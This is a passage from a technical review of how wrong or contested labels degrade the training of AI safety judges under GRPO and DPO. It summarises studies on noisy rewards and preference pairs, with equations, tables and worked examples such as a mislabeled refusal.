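where TPR is the share of correct rollouts that earn the reward and FPR is the share of incorrect rollouts that earn it. A perfect reward has *J* = 1, and a coin toss has *J* = 0. If *w* is the probability of an incorrect answer and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the recorded rewards, the expected push towards correct answers is

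$$w(1-w)\,\frac{J}{\sigma}.$$

Everything in this expression except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines whether the model gets better or worse. The model learns when *J* is above zero, drifts without a consistent direction when *J* is zero, and gets steadily worse when *J* is below zero.

Rad and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels using Python problems that software can check. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 problems in groups of eight, without a drift penalty, and flipped the test results independently for each rollout. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt. Results after training are averages over five runs.

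| *J* | Correct programs denied the reward | Incorrect programs given the reward | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.16% |

The change of sign is clear, but the collapse at −0.1 is steeper than such a small negative value would suggest. Rad and colleagues think the training software may have worsened the collapse by giving no reward to answers over the length limit.

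Rad and colleagues also predict that, as long as *J* is positive, noise changes how fast the model learns but not its final accuracy. The experiment supports this less well, because it ended after 1,410 steps with the noisy runs still behind. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, cites experiments in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. Those runs had a fixed length, a drift penalty and no clipping of updates. With a drift penalty, Rad and colleagues' equations predict that final accuracy does depend on *J*.

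A wrong label in a dataset stays the same for every rollout and on every pass, so it is not noise of this kind. On the mislabeled refusal, no correct rollout earns the reward and every incorrect one does, so TPR is 0, FPR is 1, and *J* is −1.

Suppose 20% of a judge's labels are wrong. If the errors were redrawn for each rollout, *J* would be 0.6 on every item, and the judge would improve on all of them, only more slowly. With fixed labels, *J* is 1 on four fifths of the items and −1 on the rest. The average is still 0.6, but a fifth of the items now train the judge in the wrong direction at full strength. (Applying *J* to single items in this way is the author's own step.)

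Rad and colleagues' equations also imply that when several lines of reasoning lead to rewarded answers, the one that was most common at the start tends to crowd out the others. With *J* at −1, the rewarded answers are the wrong ones, so the judge should end up relying on whichever argument for the wrong verdict was most common at the start.

Redrawing the noise for each rollout can do more harm than flipping the rewards of whole groups. Gupta and Joshi report experiments by Plesner and colleagues in which flipping up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is that many groups are unanimous. If all eight rollouts are right and the whole group's reward flips, the rewards are still equal, so every advantage stays at zero. If only one reward flips, that correct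 rollout gets an advantage of −2.65. When a judge's eight verdicts agree, this penalty can only act on differences in the reasoning.

### Active and inactive labels

A model can learn a wrong answer from GRPO only if it sometimes produces that answer. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls a wrong label active if the model has some chance of producing it and inactive if it has none. An active label gives rollouts with the wrong answer a positive advantage, while an inactive one gives every rollout a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from the item.

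Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems with both kinds of wrong label. For inactive labels, they replaced correct answers with text the model was unlikely to write. For active labels, they used wrong answers the model had just produced during training. This is harsher than using a fixed wrong answer because the label always matches an answer in the group. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 24.8% before this training.

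| Share of labels wrong | Inactive wrong labels | Active wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Scores with active and inactive labels differed by less than 2 points when those labels made up between 30% and 70% of the total. Over the same range, the gap was 5 to 8 points on three benchmarks from other subjects. With 90% active labels, the model scored lower on both sets of benchmarks than it had before training, but with 90% inactive labels it still improved on both.

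When a judge chooses between two verdicts, a wrong label is rarely inactive, because it stays inactive only if the judge almost never gives the wrong verdict on that item. A mathematics problem has countless possible wrong answers, so a typing mistake in the answer key may produce one that no model would ever write. A wrong safety label, however, is always the other verdict, which the prompt gives as an option. If the judge gives that verdict 5% of the time, a single group of eight responses will probably not include it, but over ten passes there is a 98% chance that it appears at least once.

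Having only two verdicts also means that a wrong label makes every reward for that item wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a mathematics experiment that used the model's own majority answer as the label. At the start of training, only 37% of these labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were, because most wrong rollouts didn't match the wrong label and so correctly earned no reward. With two verdicts and the same number of rollouts for every item, 37% correct labels would give 37% correct rewards.

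Labels that come from the model in training are especially likely to be active. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares GRPO on true labels with GRPO on the model's majority votes. With majority votes, performance rose and then fell rapidly. The votes' accuracy had already been falling, because wrong votes trained the model to repeat them. Training stayed stable when the researchers masked the wrong votes. A safety judge could decline in the same way if its developer labeled new items with the judge's own verdicts.

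### Early correctness coherence

Correct labels can partly offset the effect of wrong ones. Yang and colleagues trained a model on data with half the labels wrong and tracked its most common answer to each problem. Early in training, the accuracy of these answers rose at about the same rate on mislabeled and correctly labeled problems. It passed 60% on both before accuracy on the mislabeled problems fell behind. Yang and colleagues call this pattern early correctness coherence and use the early phase to correct labels during training.

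Their explanation is that all the problems share the same parameters, so an update that teaches a method on one problem also helps with others. They prove a version of this under three conditions. The model must start out more likely to give the correct answer than the wrong label. Updates towards correct answers on clean items must, on average, also favour the correct answers on mislabeled items, with a strength of at least $\gamma$. The share of wrong labels must lie below

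$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n},$$

where $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabeled items. If these are equal, the limit is 50% for $\gamma = 1$ and 20% for $\gamma = 0.25$.

This should work well for a safety judge when the labeling errors are scattered. If one refusal in twenty has the wrong label, training on the other nineteen teaches the judge to accept refusals, and its verdict on the mislabeled one improves too.

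It should work badly when the mistakes concentrate on one kind of item. In the earlier example, annotators mislabel 60% of the refusals but only 15% of items overall, which looks well below the limit. But the items most similar to a mislabeled refusal are other refusals, and most of those are mislabeled too, so the shared updates would spread the mistake. The first condition may also fail, because a starting model that grades the request instead of the response would already favour the wrong verdict. This is a prediction from Yang and colleagues' theorem, as they did not test concentrated errors.

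### The dispute over robustness

Several papers from 2025 suggested that reinforcement learning tolerates many wrong labels. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely on wrong labels. They sampled 64 answers to each problem, took the most common one as its label, and kept only the problems where this label was wrong. After 300 steps, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, had risen by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for training on true answers. Rewards assigned by coin toss raised it by 21.4 points.

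Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, flipped the rewards on a share of the questions. According to Gupta and Joshi, Qwen2.5-7B started at 4.8% on MATH-500 and reached 75.9% with no questions flipped and 72.0% with 40% flipped. It learned nothing with 50% flipped, as expected when *J* = 0. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% flipped.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that these claims of robustness are mistaken. They checked 20 random examples from Shao and colleagues' "incorrect" data and found that 8 of the answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the answer key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software failed to recognise the right answer because it was in a different format.

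Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole set. GPT-5 Pro listed every valid answer to each problem, and a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge compared the supposedly wrong answers with those lists. Zhu and Kang checked 100 of the judge's decisions by hand, revised its instructions, and found no errors in the final sample of 100. The process removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems paired with wrong answers.

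Some correct answers may remain in the data, and any that do would make the measured harm too small. If only 16.4% of the original answers had been correct, a random sample of 20 would contain 8 or more correct answers only about 1% of the time (author's own calculation). Zhu and Kang describe the 16.4% figure as a minimum.

Zhu and Kang retrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned data, in which the labels were the model's own mistakes. Compared with training on correct answers, accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 points lower on problems from AIME and 8.5 points lower on problems from AMC, two American mathematics competitions. The model did no better than one rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. When the labels were random numbers instead, it scored 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model. Smaller shares of wrong answers did less harm, with an average loss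 of 1.5 points when 10% were wrong, but Zhu and Kang found no harmless level.

The paper attributes the losses to a feedback loop in which training reinforced the model's existing errors. The wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give, so it could match them easily, and its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the correct ones. It also explored less. With one attempt per problem it still beat the untrained model, but with several attempts it solved up to 6.1% fewer problems.

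Zhu and Kang next tried five variants of GRPO on data with half the answers wrong.

| Variant | What it changes | 
|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | Removes the division by the standard deviation |
| TIS | Corrects for differences between the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains on them |
| DAPO | Discards groups with equal rewards and clips increases and decreases differently |
| SAPO | Adapts the clipping |
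| PGFC | Corrects the update for a known noise rate |

No variant beat plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all of them stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below plain GRPO trained on correct data. PGFC failed even though Zhu and Kang gave it the true noise rate. It assumes that errors are random, but these depended on the question. Discarding groups with equal rewards could even harm a safety judge. Those groups contribute nothing to learning anyway, so discarding them would shift more of the training to mislabeled items where the judge's verdicts vary and the wrong label affects what it learns.

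Zhu and Kang's last experiment used real human mistakes in data for Text2SQL, the task of turning a plain-language question into a database query. They checked 600 examples from BIRD, a popular Text2SQL dataset, and corrected 372 (62%). They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and corrected versions, and tested them on questions whose answers others had already corrected. Models trained on the original version scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower than those trained on the corrected one. PGFC again did not help consistently, and models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points below those trained on corrected data.

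The results from mathematics conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Zhu and Kang, like Shao and colleagues, found that a Qwen model improved after training on wrong answers. The two papers disagree about how close it came to the model trained on correct answers, partly because of the contaminated data. The length of training may explain some of the rest, since Shao and colleagues reported results after 300 steps, while Zhu and Kang trained for about 600 and saw the model with wrong labels peak near step 200. Zhu and Kang object to Lv and colleagues' use of random flips, because a real checker with a wrong answer key makes the same mistake every time. Gupta and Joshi settle most of the dispute with a similar distinction, finding that models tolerate random flips better than wrong labels that match their own mistakes.

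Even so, the harm from wrong labels depends on the model and subject. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the harmful kind of wrong label by replacing correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of labels wrong, while Llama got worse when 50% or more were wrong. Llama's rewards during training were almost the same at every error rate, which suggests that it was memorising the labels.

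The gains from random rewards are also poor evidence that labels don't matter. Shao and colleagues found that these gains rarely appeared in Llama or OLMo models. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code to work through a problem, and is more accurate when it does. Training made it write code more often whatever the reward. In a revised version of the paper, they attribute this to the way GRPO clips its updates, which can amplify behaviors a model already has. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. Another possible explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Chandak, Goel and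 Prabhu add that training should at least outperform a prompt with a few worked examples, which requires no training.

Zhu and Kang limit their conclusions to outcome rewards on deterministic tasks (mathematics and Text2SQL) and leave open-ended subjects to future work. A safety judge is also trained with an outcome reward, but some of its items have no correct answer, which would complicate repeating their experiment. Reversing the label of an evenly contested item doesn't make the label wrong, so a "100% wrong" safety dataset made by reversing every label would be contaminated with labels that aren't wrong, much as Shao and colleagues' data was.

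On clear items, wrong labels harm a judge more than they harm a mathematics model. Zhu and Kang's models lost only a few points when half the answers were wrong, because the correct half still rewarded the right methods. If half of a judge's labels are wrong at random, "safe" and "unsafe" are equally likely on every item, so the labels contain no information about the right verdict. If all of them are wrong, the judge learns to give the opposite verdict.

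## What preference pairs do with a wrong or contested label

DPO trains on texts that the developer has already collected, so a wrong label can affect even a judge that no longer gives the wrong verdict. In GRPO, a wrong label mostly produces groups with no signal for such a judge. How strongly each DPO pair affects the judge depends on the margin.

### The weight on a reversed pair

DPO's weight on each pair comes from the slope of $\log \sigma(m)$, which is $1-\sigma(m)$, or $\sigma(-m)$. Rafailov and colleagues explain this weight as a measure of how wrongly the model orders the two texts, which is true only if the label is right. In a reversed pair the "chosen" text is the worse one, so a model that has learned to favour the better text has a negative margin $m$, and DPO treats this as a mistake to correct.

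If the model favours the better of two texts by a margin of 2, a reversed pair has about seven times the weight of a correct one. The ratio is $e$ to the power of that margin, so it grows as the model improves. The table shows the effect of reversing 10% of a set of similar pairs.

| Margin in favour of the better text | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a reversed pair | Share of the total pull from reversed pairs |
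|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 45% |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 50% |

At a margin of 2.2 the two groups cancel and the model stops improving. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) proves more generally that if a share $\eta$ of the labels are flipped at random, the DPO loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 1-\eta$, which means a margin of $\log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$. With 1% flipped the margin settles at 4.6, and with 20% at 1.4. The model still favours the better text, but less strongly. This assumes that the model treats the reversed pairs like the others. If it memorises individual pairs, it moves towards the recorded label on each one.

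The margin measures change since the start of training, not confidence. A judge may be 99% sure of the right verdict before DPO begins, but its margin on a reversed pair still starts at zero and the pair's weight at 0.5, the same as for every other pair. The margin turns negative and the weight rises only later, once training on other pairs has moved the judge further towards the right verdict.

A developer can't simply remove the weight. Rafailov and colleagues tried this and found that the language model could degenerate.

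### Contested items with both orders recorded

Suppose several annotators label the drug-mule item and the developer builds a judgement pair from each label. A share *q* of the pairs then prefers the "unsafe" judgement, and the rest prefer the "safe" one. With *m* as the margin in favour of "unsafe", the average loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m).$$

Its slope is $\sigma(m) - q$, so the loss is lowest where $\sigma(m) = q$, or

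$$m = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

An even split gives a margin of 0, a 60–40 split gives 0.41, and a 90–10 split gives 2.20. The average outcome reward, by contrast, is highest when the judge always gives the majority verdict.

The judge's verdicts can still be far more lopsided than the annotators' votes, because the margin is $\beta$ times the change in log-odds. Take a judge that writes only a verdict and starts out undecided. At the best margin, its odds of saying "unsafe" are

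$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, a judge trained on a 60–40 split among annotators outputs "unsafe" 60% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common choice, the odds of "unsafe" are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, which is 98% of the time. Even a 55–45 split gives 88%. A developer could recover *q* by comparing the trained judge with its reference model, but an operator who sees only the verdicts would think the item was clear-cut.

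### One recorded order

With one label per item, each pair appears in only one order. The loss at margin $m$ is then $-\log\sigma(m)$, which is 0.13 at $m = 2$ and 0.02 at $m = 4$. It keeps falling as the margin grows, so no finite margin is optimal.

In *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) criticize DPO for overfitting when the data show one text always beating another. The drift penalty is supposed to keep the model near its reference. But the Bradley–Terry model can fit such data only with an infinite difference in score, and the best model then gives the losing text a probability of zero, however strong the penalty is.

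In their example, 80% of people prefer the first text in a pair. If only a few people vote, they may all choose that text, making the preference look certain. With one annotator, the preference always looks certain, whichever text that annotator picks. With three, the vote on an 80–20 item is still unanimous 52% of the time. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) raises the same objection to datasets with one comparison per prompt.

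In practice, training ends long before the margin becomes infinite, because the weight shrinks as the margin grows. If training could change only the margin, reaching 4 would take about seven times as many steps as reaching 2, and reaching 6 would take about seven times as many as reaching 4. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues accept that stopping early limits the problem. But stopping early does not separate contested pairs from clear ones, because a single vote on either kind raises the margin at the same rate.

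They also argue that the older method, which trains a separate reward model, suffers less. Developers regularise reward models, which keeps the scores finite, so the drift penalty can limit how far the trained model moves. DPO avoids training a reward model but loses this protection.

### IPO and its fixed target

Their remedy starts from a more general aim, which is to maximise the average of some increasing function $\Psi(p)$, minus a drift penalty. Here *p* is the probability that people prefer a text to a randomly drawn alternative. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to $\Psi(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This function has no upper limit, and raising *p* from 98% to 98.7% increases it as much as raising *p* from 50% to 60%.

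Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses $\Psi(p) = p$ instead, which can't exceed 1. The resulting loss on a recorded pair is, up to a constant factor, $(m - \tfrac{1}{2})^2$. It is lowest when the margin $m$ is one half, so widening the margin beyond that increases the loss.

*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) puts both losses in a common form, along with a third called SLiC, which uses $\max(0, 1-m)$. We can use these formulas to work out the best margin for any split of votes.

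| Votes for the first text | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | anything from −1 to 1 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 100%, including a single vote | no finite margin | 0.50 | 1 or more |

When each item has several votes, DPO and IPO both give contested items smaller margins, while SLiC follows the majority. With only one vote per item, none of the three can identify the contested items. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) criticises IPO's uniform target because it strengthens the training signal on hard pairs, where the true margin is small, and weakens it on easy ones. IPO's target is a margin of one half, which is where DPO would settle if annotators split 62 to 38, so IPO in effect treats each lone vote as a 62–38 split. That target is close to right for a mildly contested item, too large for an evenly split one and much too small for a clear one.

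The fixed target limits the damage from a reversed pair. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that a model can fit an IPO pair perfectly and still rank the two texts in the opposite order, if the reference model favoured that order strongly enough. With a penalty strength of 0.1, fitting a pair changes the odds by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. A judge that began with odds of 200 to 1 for the right judgement would therefore still favour it after fitting a reversed pair. The same limit means that fitting a correctly labelled pair would not be enough to correct a judge that began with odds of 200 to 1 for the wrong judgement.

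### How wrong labels enter judgement pairs

The refusal about Madonna's Pilates trainer is wrongly labeled "unsafe", so a developer who samples judgements of it and sorts them by the label gets a reversed pair. The preferred judgement might be that the refusal is unsafe because the user wanted private information, and the rejected one that it is safe because the chatbot declined.

As in GRPO, the update changes the reasoning along with the verdict, so the mistake can spread to refusals with correct labels.

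A judgement pair sampled from the judge can exist only if the judge produced both verdicts. If it gives the labeled verdict with probability *p* and the developer takes *k* samples, the chance of getting both is

$$1 - p^k - (1-p)^k.$$

A GRPO group carries a signal under the same condition, so the figures for groups of eight also apply here. If a judge gives the wrong verdict on a mislabeled item 5% of the time, eight samples yield a pair 34% of the time. Sampling therefore screens out many label errors on items that the judge usually judges correctly.

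But the formula is the same if *p* and $1-p$ are swapped, so on easy items the screen removes correct labels as often as wrong ones. The number of wrong labels falls, but their share may stay the same or rise. Suppose 900 of 1,000 items are easy, with 5% of labels wrong and a judge that is right 99% of the time. The other 100 are hard, with 25% of labels wrong and a judge that is right 60% of the time. Overall, 7% of the labels are wrong, but eight samples per item would give about 168 pairs, of which 17% would be reversed. Contested items would also get through the screen, because a judge's verdicts on them probably vary between samples too.

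GuardReasoner's weighting makes this worse because it gives more weight to items on which most outputs contradicted the label. If a judge is usually right, those are the mislabeled items. The weights run from 0.8 to 1.2, so a wrong label could count for up to 1.5 times as much as a correct label on an equally easy item, before DPO applies its own weight.

Other ways of building the pairs don't screen out any mislabeled items. If a safety developer used hints to get the verdict that the judge hadn't produced on its own, as *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* does, every mislabeled item would produce a reversed pair. The preferred text in that pair would be an argument the judge wrote only because the hint gave it the answer.

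A wrong label can also affect the judge before DPO begins. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the model that generated the texts as the reference model. If that model isn't available, they first train a reference model on the preferred texts. When some pairs are reversed, this step teaches the judge some wrong judgements, and DPO then pushes it further in the same direction.

### How wrong labels enter response pairs

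The simplest error in a response pair is a slip, where the annotator clicks the wrong response or misreads the question. If one response to the drug-mule question gives advice on avoiding border checks and the other refuses, an annotator who slips marks the smuggling advice as preferred. Someone could find the error by rereading the pair.

A label is harder to correct when the annotator had to choose between two equally safe responses. Suppose both responses politely refuse to discuss the Pilates trainer, and the annotator picks the shorter or friendlier one because the form requires a winner. Reversing the label would not help, because the two responses should get the same safety score. If annotators choose at random, their choices roughly cancel out over many pairs, but if they consistently prefer the friendlier refusal, the judge learns to score friendlier responses as safer.

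Wrong and contested labels call for different corrections. According to *PLC-DPO* (2026), most methods for noisy preferences reweight a pair, smooth its label, filter it out or adjust its margin, without determining whether to reverse the pair or treat it as having no direction.

Some datasets let annotators record a tie. HelpSteer2, a set of human comparisons of chatbot responses, uses seven levels from −3 ("significantly worse") to +3 ("significantly better"), with 0 for responses that are about equal. But graded labels alone do not keep the scores finite. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models that learn where each level begins and ends on the scale of score differences. They prove that if a model places every training pair in its labelled level, multiplying all the scores and boundaries by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss,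 so they add a penalty on large boundaries.

### Experiments with reward models

Two recent studies measure how noisy pairs affect reward models, and Im and Li's study measures how they affect policies, meaning models that write text. The difference matters because a DPO-trained judge is a policy, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' argument implies that reward models may be less affected than policies by labels that rest on a single vote. None of the three studies trains a safety judge on written judgements.

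Afsharrad and colleagues trained a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer2 after replacing between 25% and 100% of the dataset's labels with random draws from the seven levels. They then tested the model on RewardBench and RM-Bench, which check whether it scores the better response higher. A random draw reverses a pair three times in seven, since it can also keep the original direction or produce a tie. The second column of the table accounts for this.

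| Labels replaced | Pairs reversed, leaving out original ties | RewardBench safety | RewardBench average | RM-Bench safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 89.7% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| 25% | 11% | 88.5% | 80.4% | 83.9% |
| 50% | 21% | 87.8% | 75.7% | 82.6% |
| 75% | 32% | 74.3% | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| 100% | 43% | 48.0% | 53.2% | 39.8% |

With half the labels replaced, the RewardBench safety score fell by 1.9 points and the reasoning score by 18.5. Afsharrad and colleagues suggest that safety preferences give a clearer signal. But with 75% replaced, the safety score was down 15.4 points and the reasoning score 8.0. The reasoning score rose from 61.9% to 72.4% between those two conditions, so differences of a few points may be chance.

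A second test moved labels up or down by one level. Even with every label moved, the RewardBench average was 84.6%, slightly above the score on clean data. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a one-level move can turn a slight preference into a tie but cannot reverse it.

The noise tests used only the reward model with learned boundaries, so they don't show how an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would have done. With clean data, the ordinary model made 433 errors on RewardBench, compared with 282 for the model with learned boundaries. In those errors, the ordinary model scored the wrong response higher by an average of 3.8, compared with 0.5 for the other model. Some of the difference between those averages may come from the penalty on large boundaries, which probably shrinks all the scores.

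*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used noise that resembles disagreement more than accidental mistakes. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, used in place of annotators, scored 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers paired the responses to make 300,000 comparisons. In the clean version, the response with the higher score always won. In the noisy version, it won with the Bradley–Terry probability, and 33.6% of the labels differed from the clean ones. Each noisy label was drawn once and stayed fixed. Most of the flips were in pairs with similar scores, because a score difference of 0.2 gives a 45% chance of a flip and a difference of 3 gives a 5% chance.

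Aouad and colleagues trained small reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Each model then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to new prompts, and the researchers checked its choice against the large model's scores. With clean labels, the chosen response's improvement over an average one grew linearly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where *M* is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. For the next size up, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%.

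These percentages measure how well the curve fits, not how good the chosen responses are. Noise could lower every point on the curve without changing the fit, so the result doesn't show that flipping a third of the labels is harmless. Aouad and colleagues suspect that the flips average out only with more comparisons. On their curve, that would take many more, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%. They didn't train any policies and leave that to future work.

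### Theory and experiments with policies

Im and Li study policies trained with DPO, IPO and SLiC, and model two kinds of noise. Label errors correspond to their mislabeled dataset, in which each pair is reversed with the same probability $\varepsilon$. Contested items correspond to their uncertain dataset, in which the chance of a reversal depends on how close the two responses are in true quality.

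In their theory, every pair contains the same two one-word answers, and the item determines which is better. This is close to a judge that gives a verdict without reasoning. Items with the same correct answer form a cluster in the model's internal representation. If the two clusters are tight and far apart, the error on new items stays close to zero for noise rates up to nearly one half, given enough data. The amount of data required grows at least in proportion to

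$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2},$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. Compared with clean labels, that is 4 times as much at a noise rate of 25% and 25 times as much at 40%. At 50% the model can only guess.

Experiments with Llama models tested whether training tolerates more wrong labels when the clusters of examples are further apart. The models were trained on statements expressing a particular attitude, with between 0% and 50% of the labels flipped, and results were averaged over ten runs. One set of statements concerned a willingness to make "acausal trades", a kind of cooperation without communication, and the other a desire to remove safety precautions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between clusters was 18.3 for the acausal trades and 5.1 for the safety precautions. As predicted, accuracy on the acausal trades held up to higher noise rates, while accuracy on the safety precautions soon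 began a steady decline. The pattern was the same for all three losses. A version of the model trained to follow instructions separated the clusters better and tolerated more noise, and a smaller model did worse on both.

Their theory counts an answer as correct if the margin is positive, which means only that training moved the model towards the right verdict. A judge that strongly favoured the wrong verdict before training could meet this condition and still give the wrong verdict afterwards.

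Im and Li expect their theorem to hold when the noise rate varies between items, with the average rate in place of $\varepsilon$. This is plausible in their model, where all items with the same answer form one cluster. Safety data may contain smaller clusters with their own error rates. If annotators mislabel most refusals but few other items, as in the earlier example, a judge that represents refusals separately would learn to call them unsafe, even if the average rate were low. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human preferences about helpfulness and harm, are noisy. Whether a judge could learn from such data would depend on which items are mislabeled.

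## The two training routes compared on the same labels

A wrong label harms a GRPO-trained judge mostly while the judge's verdicts on that example are still mixed, but it can keep harming a DPO-trained judge after the judge has learned the right verdict.

### The mislabeled refusal

A judge may start out undecided about the refusal to discuss Madonna's Pilates trainer, which WildGuardMix wrongly labels "unsafe". As it trains on correctly labeled refusals, it gradually becomes more likely to rate such replies safe. The table shows how strongly the wrong label pushes the judge toward "unsafe" as it improves. Each figure is a percentage of that method's initial push, because the absolute sizes depend on learning rates that developers set separately for each method.

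| Judge's chance of saying "unsafe" | GRPO, groups of eight | DPO, β = 0.1 | DPO, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 82% | 105% | 150% |
| 5% | 25% | 115% | 190% |
| 1% | 6% | 123% | 198% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 133% | 200% |

These calculations are for a judge that writes only a verdict, and the DPO columns assume that one fixed pair stays in the data throughout. GRPO's pull toward the wrong label fades as the judge becomes more confident in the right verdict, because most groups no longer contain an "unsafe" verdict to reward. DPO's pull is strongest when the judge is most confident in the right verdict, although it grows by only a third when beta is set to the common value of 0.1. If the judge also writes out its reasoning, DPO's margin includes changes in the probability of that reasoning, so the pull could grow faster.

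In *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge*, Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) sample DPO pairs from the judge itself instead of fixing them in advance. Their judge, EvalPlanner, compares two responses by writing an evaluation plan, carrying it out and giving a verdict. They sample five plans per item and eight executions of each plan, and drop the item if no execution reaches the labeled verdict. A safety judge that never called the refusal unsafe would therefore produce no reversed pair. But if each of the forty attempts independently had a 5% chance of saying "unsafe", the chance that at least one matched the wrong label would be 87%, compared with 34% for eight attempts.

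Saha and colleagues also pair every plan execution that reaches the labeled verdict with every one that doesn't, keeping the two orders of the responses separate. If *p* is the chance of the labeled verdict, the expected number of pairs is $120\,p(1-p)$, which is 30 when *p* is 50%, about 6 at 5% and about 1 at 1%. GRPO without standardisation also pushes the judge toward the label in proportion to $p(1-p)$, so the two routes at first give a wrong label similar emphasis. They differ later because GRPO samples again as the judge improves, while DPO keeps using the old pairs. EvalPlanner does sample again before a second round of DPO, but on new items.

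GRPO does not protect a judge that already leans towards the wrong label. If six of eight rollouts call the refusal unsafe, matching the wrong label, each gets an advantage of +0.58, while the two correct rollouts get −1.73 each. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, points out that once a model usually earns the reward, standardisation penalises its failures more than it reinforces its successes. When the label is wrong, the verdicts penalised as failures are the correct ones. DPO gives the example the same starting weight whichever way the judge leans, and reduces that weight as the judge moves towards the label.

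GRPO only delays the harm from a wrong label, even when the judge is confidently right. Mroueh proves that GRPO with a drift penalty converges to a higher rate of rewarded answers than it started with. In his equations, which assume unlimited samples, a penalty strength of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the labeled verdict by at least $e^{20}$. If that verdict is wrong, a judge that starts with a 1% chance of giving it becomes almost certain to give it. (Rad and colleagues' equations, used earlier, model the penalty differently and give a less extreme result.) A real judge doesn't reach this point because its groups are small and training ends.

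### The contested item

Suppose that 60% of annotators call an item unsafe, so *q* = 0.6. Before training, the judge is equally likely to call the item safe or unsafe, and it writes only a verdict. It learns the item separately from all others, trains on the annotators' labels in their true proportions, and continues until it reaches the best value of its objective. The penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.1 in both routes.

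The earlier calculation for DPO applies here and gives final odds of about 58 to 1, or 98% "unsafe". *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) derives the same best margin and notes that it depends on the share in the recorded labels, so noise that changes this share also changes the best margin.

For reward maximisation with a KL penalty, Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, use the form of optimum from which DPO starts, with the average reward in place of the score *s*. "Unsafe" earns 0.6 on average and "safe" earns 0.4, so the odds are

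$$e^{(2q-1)/\beta} = e^{2} \approx 7.4,$$

or 88% "unsafe". Neither route reproduces the 60:40 split.

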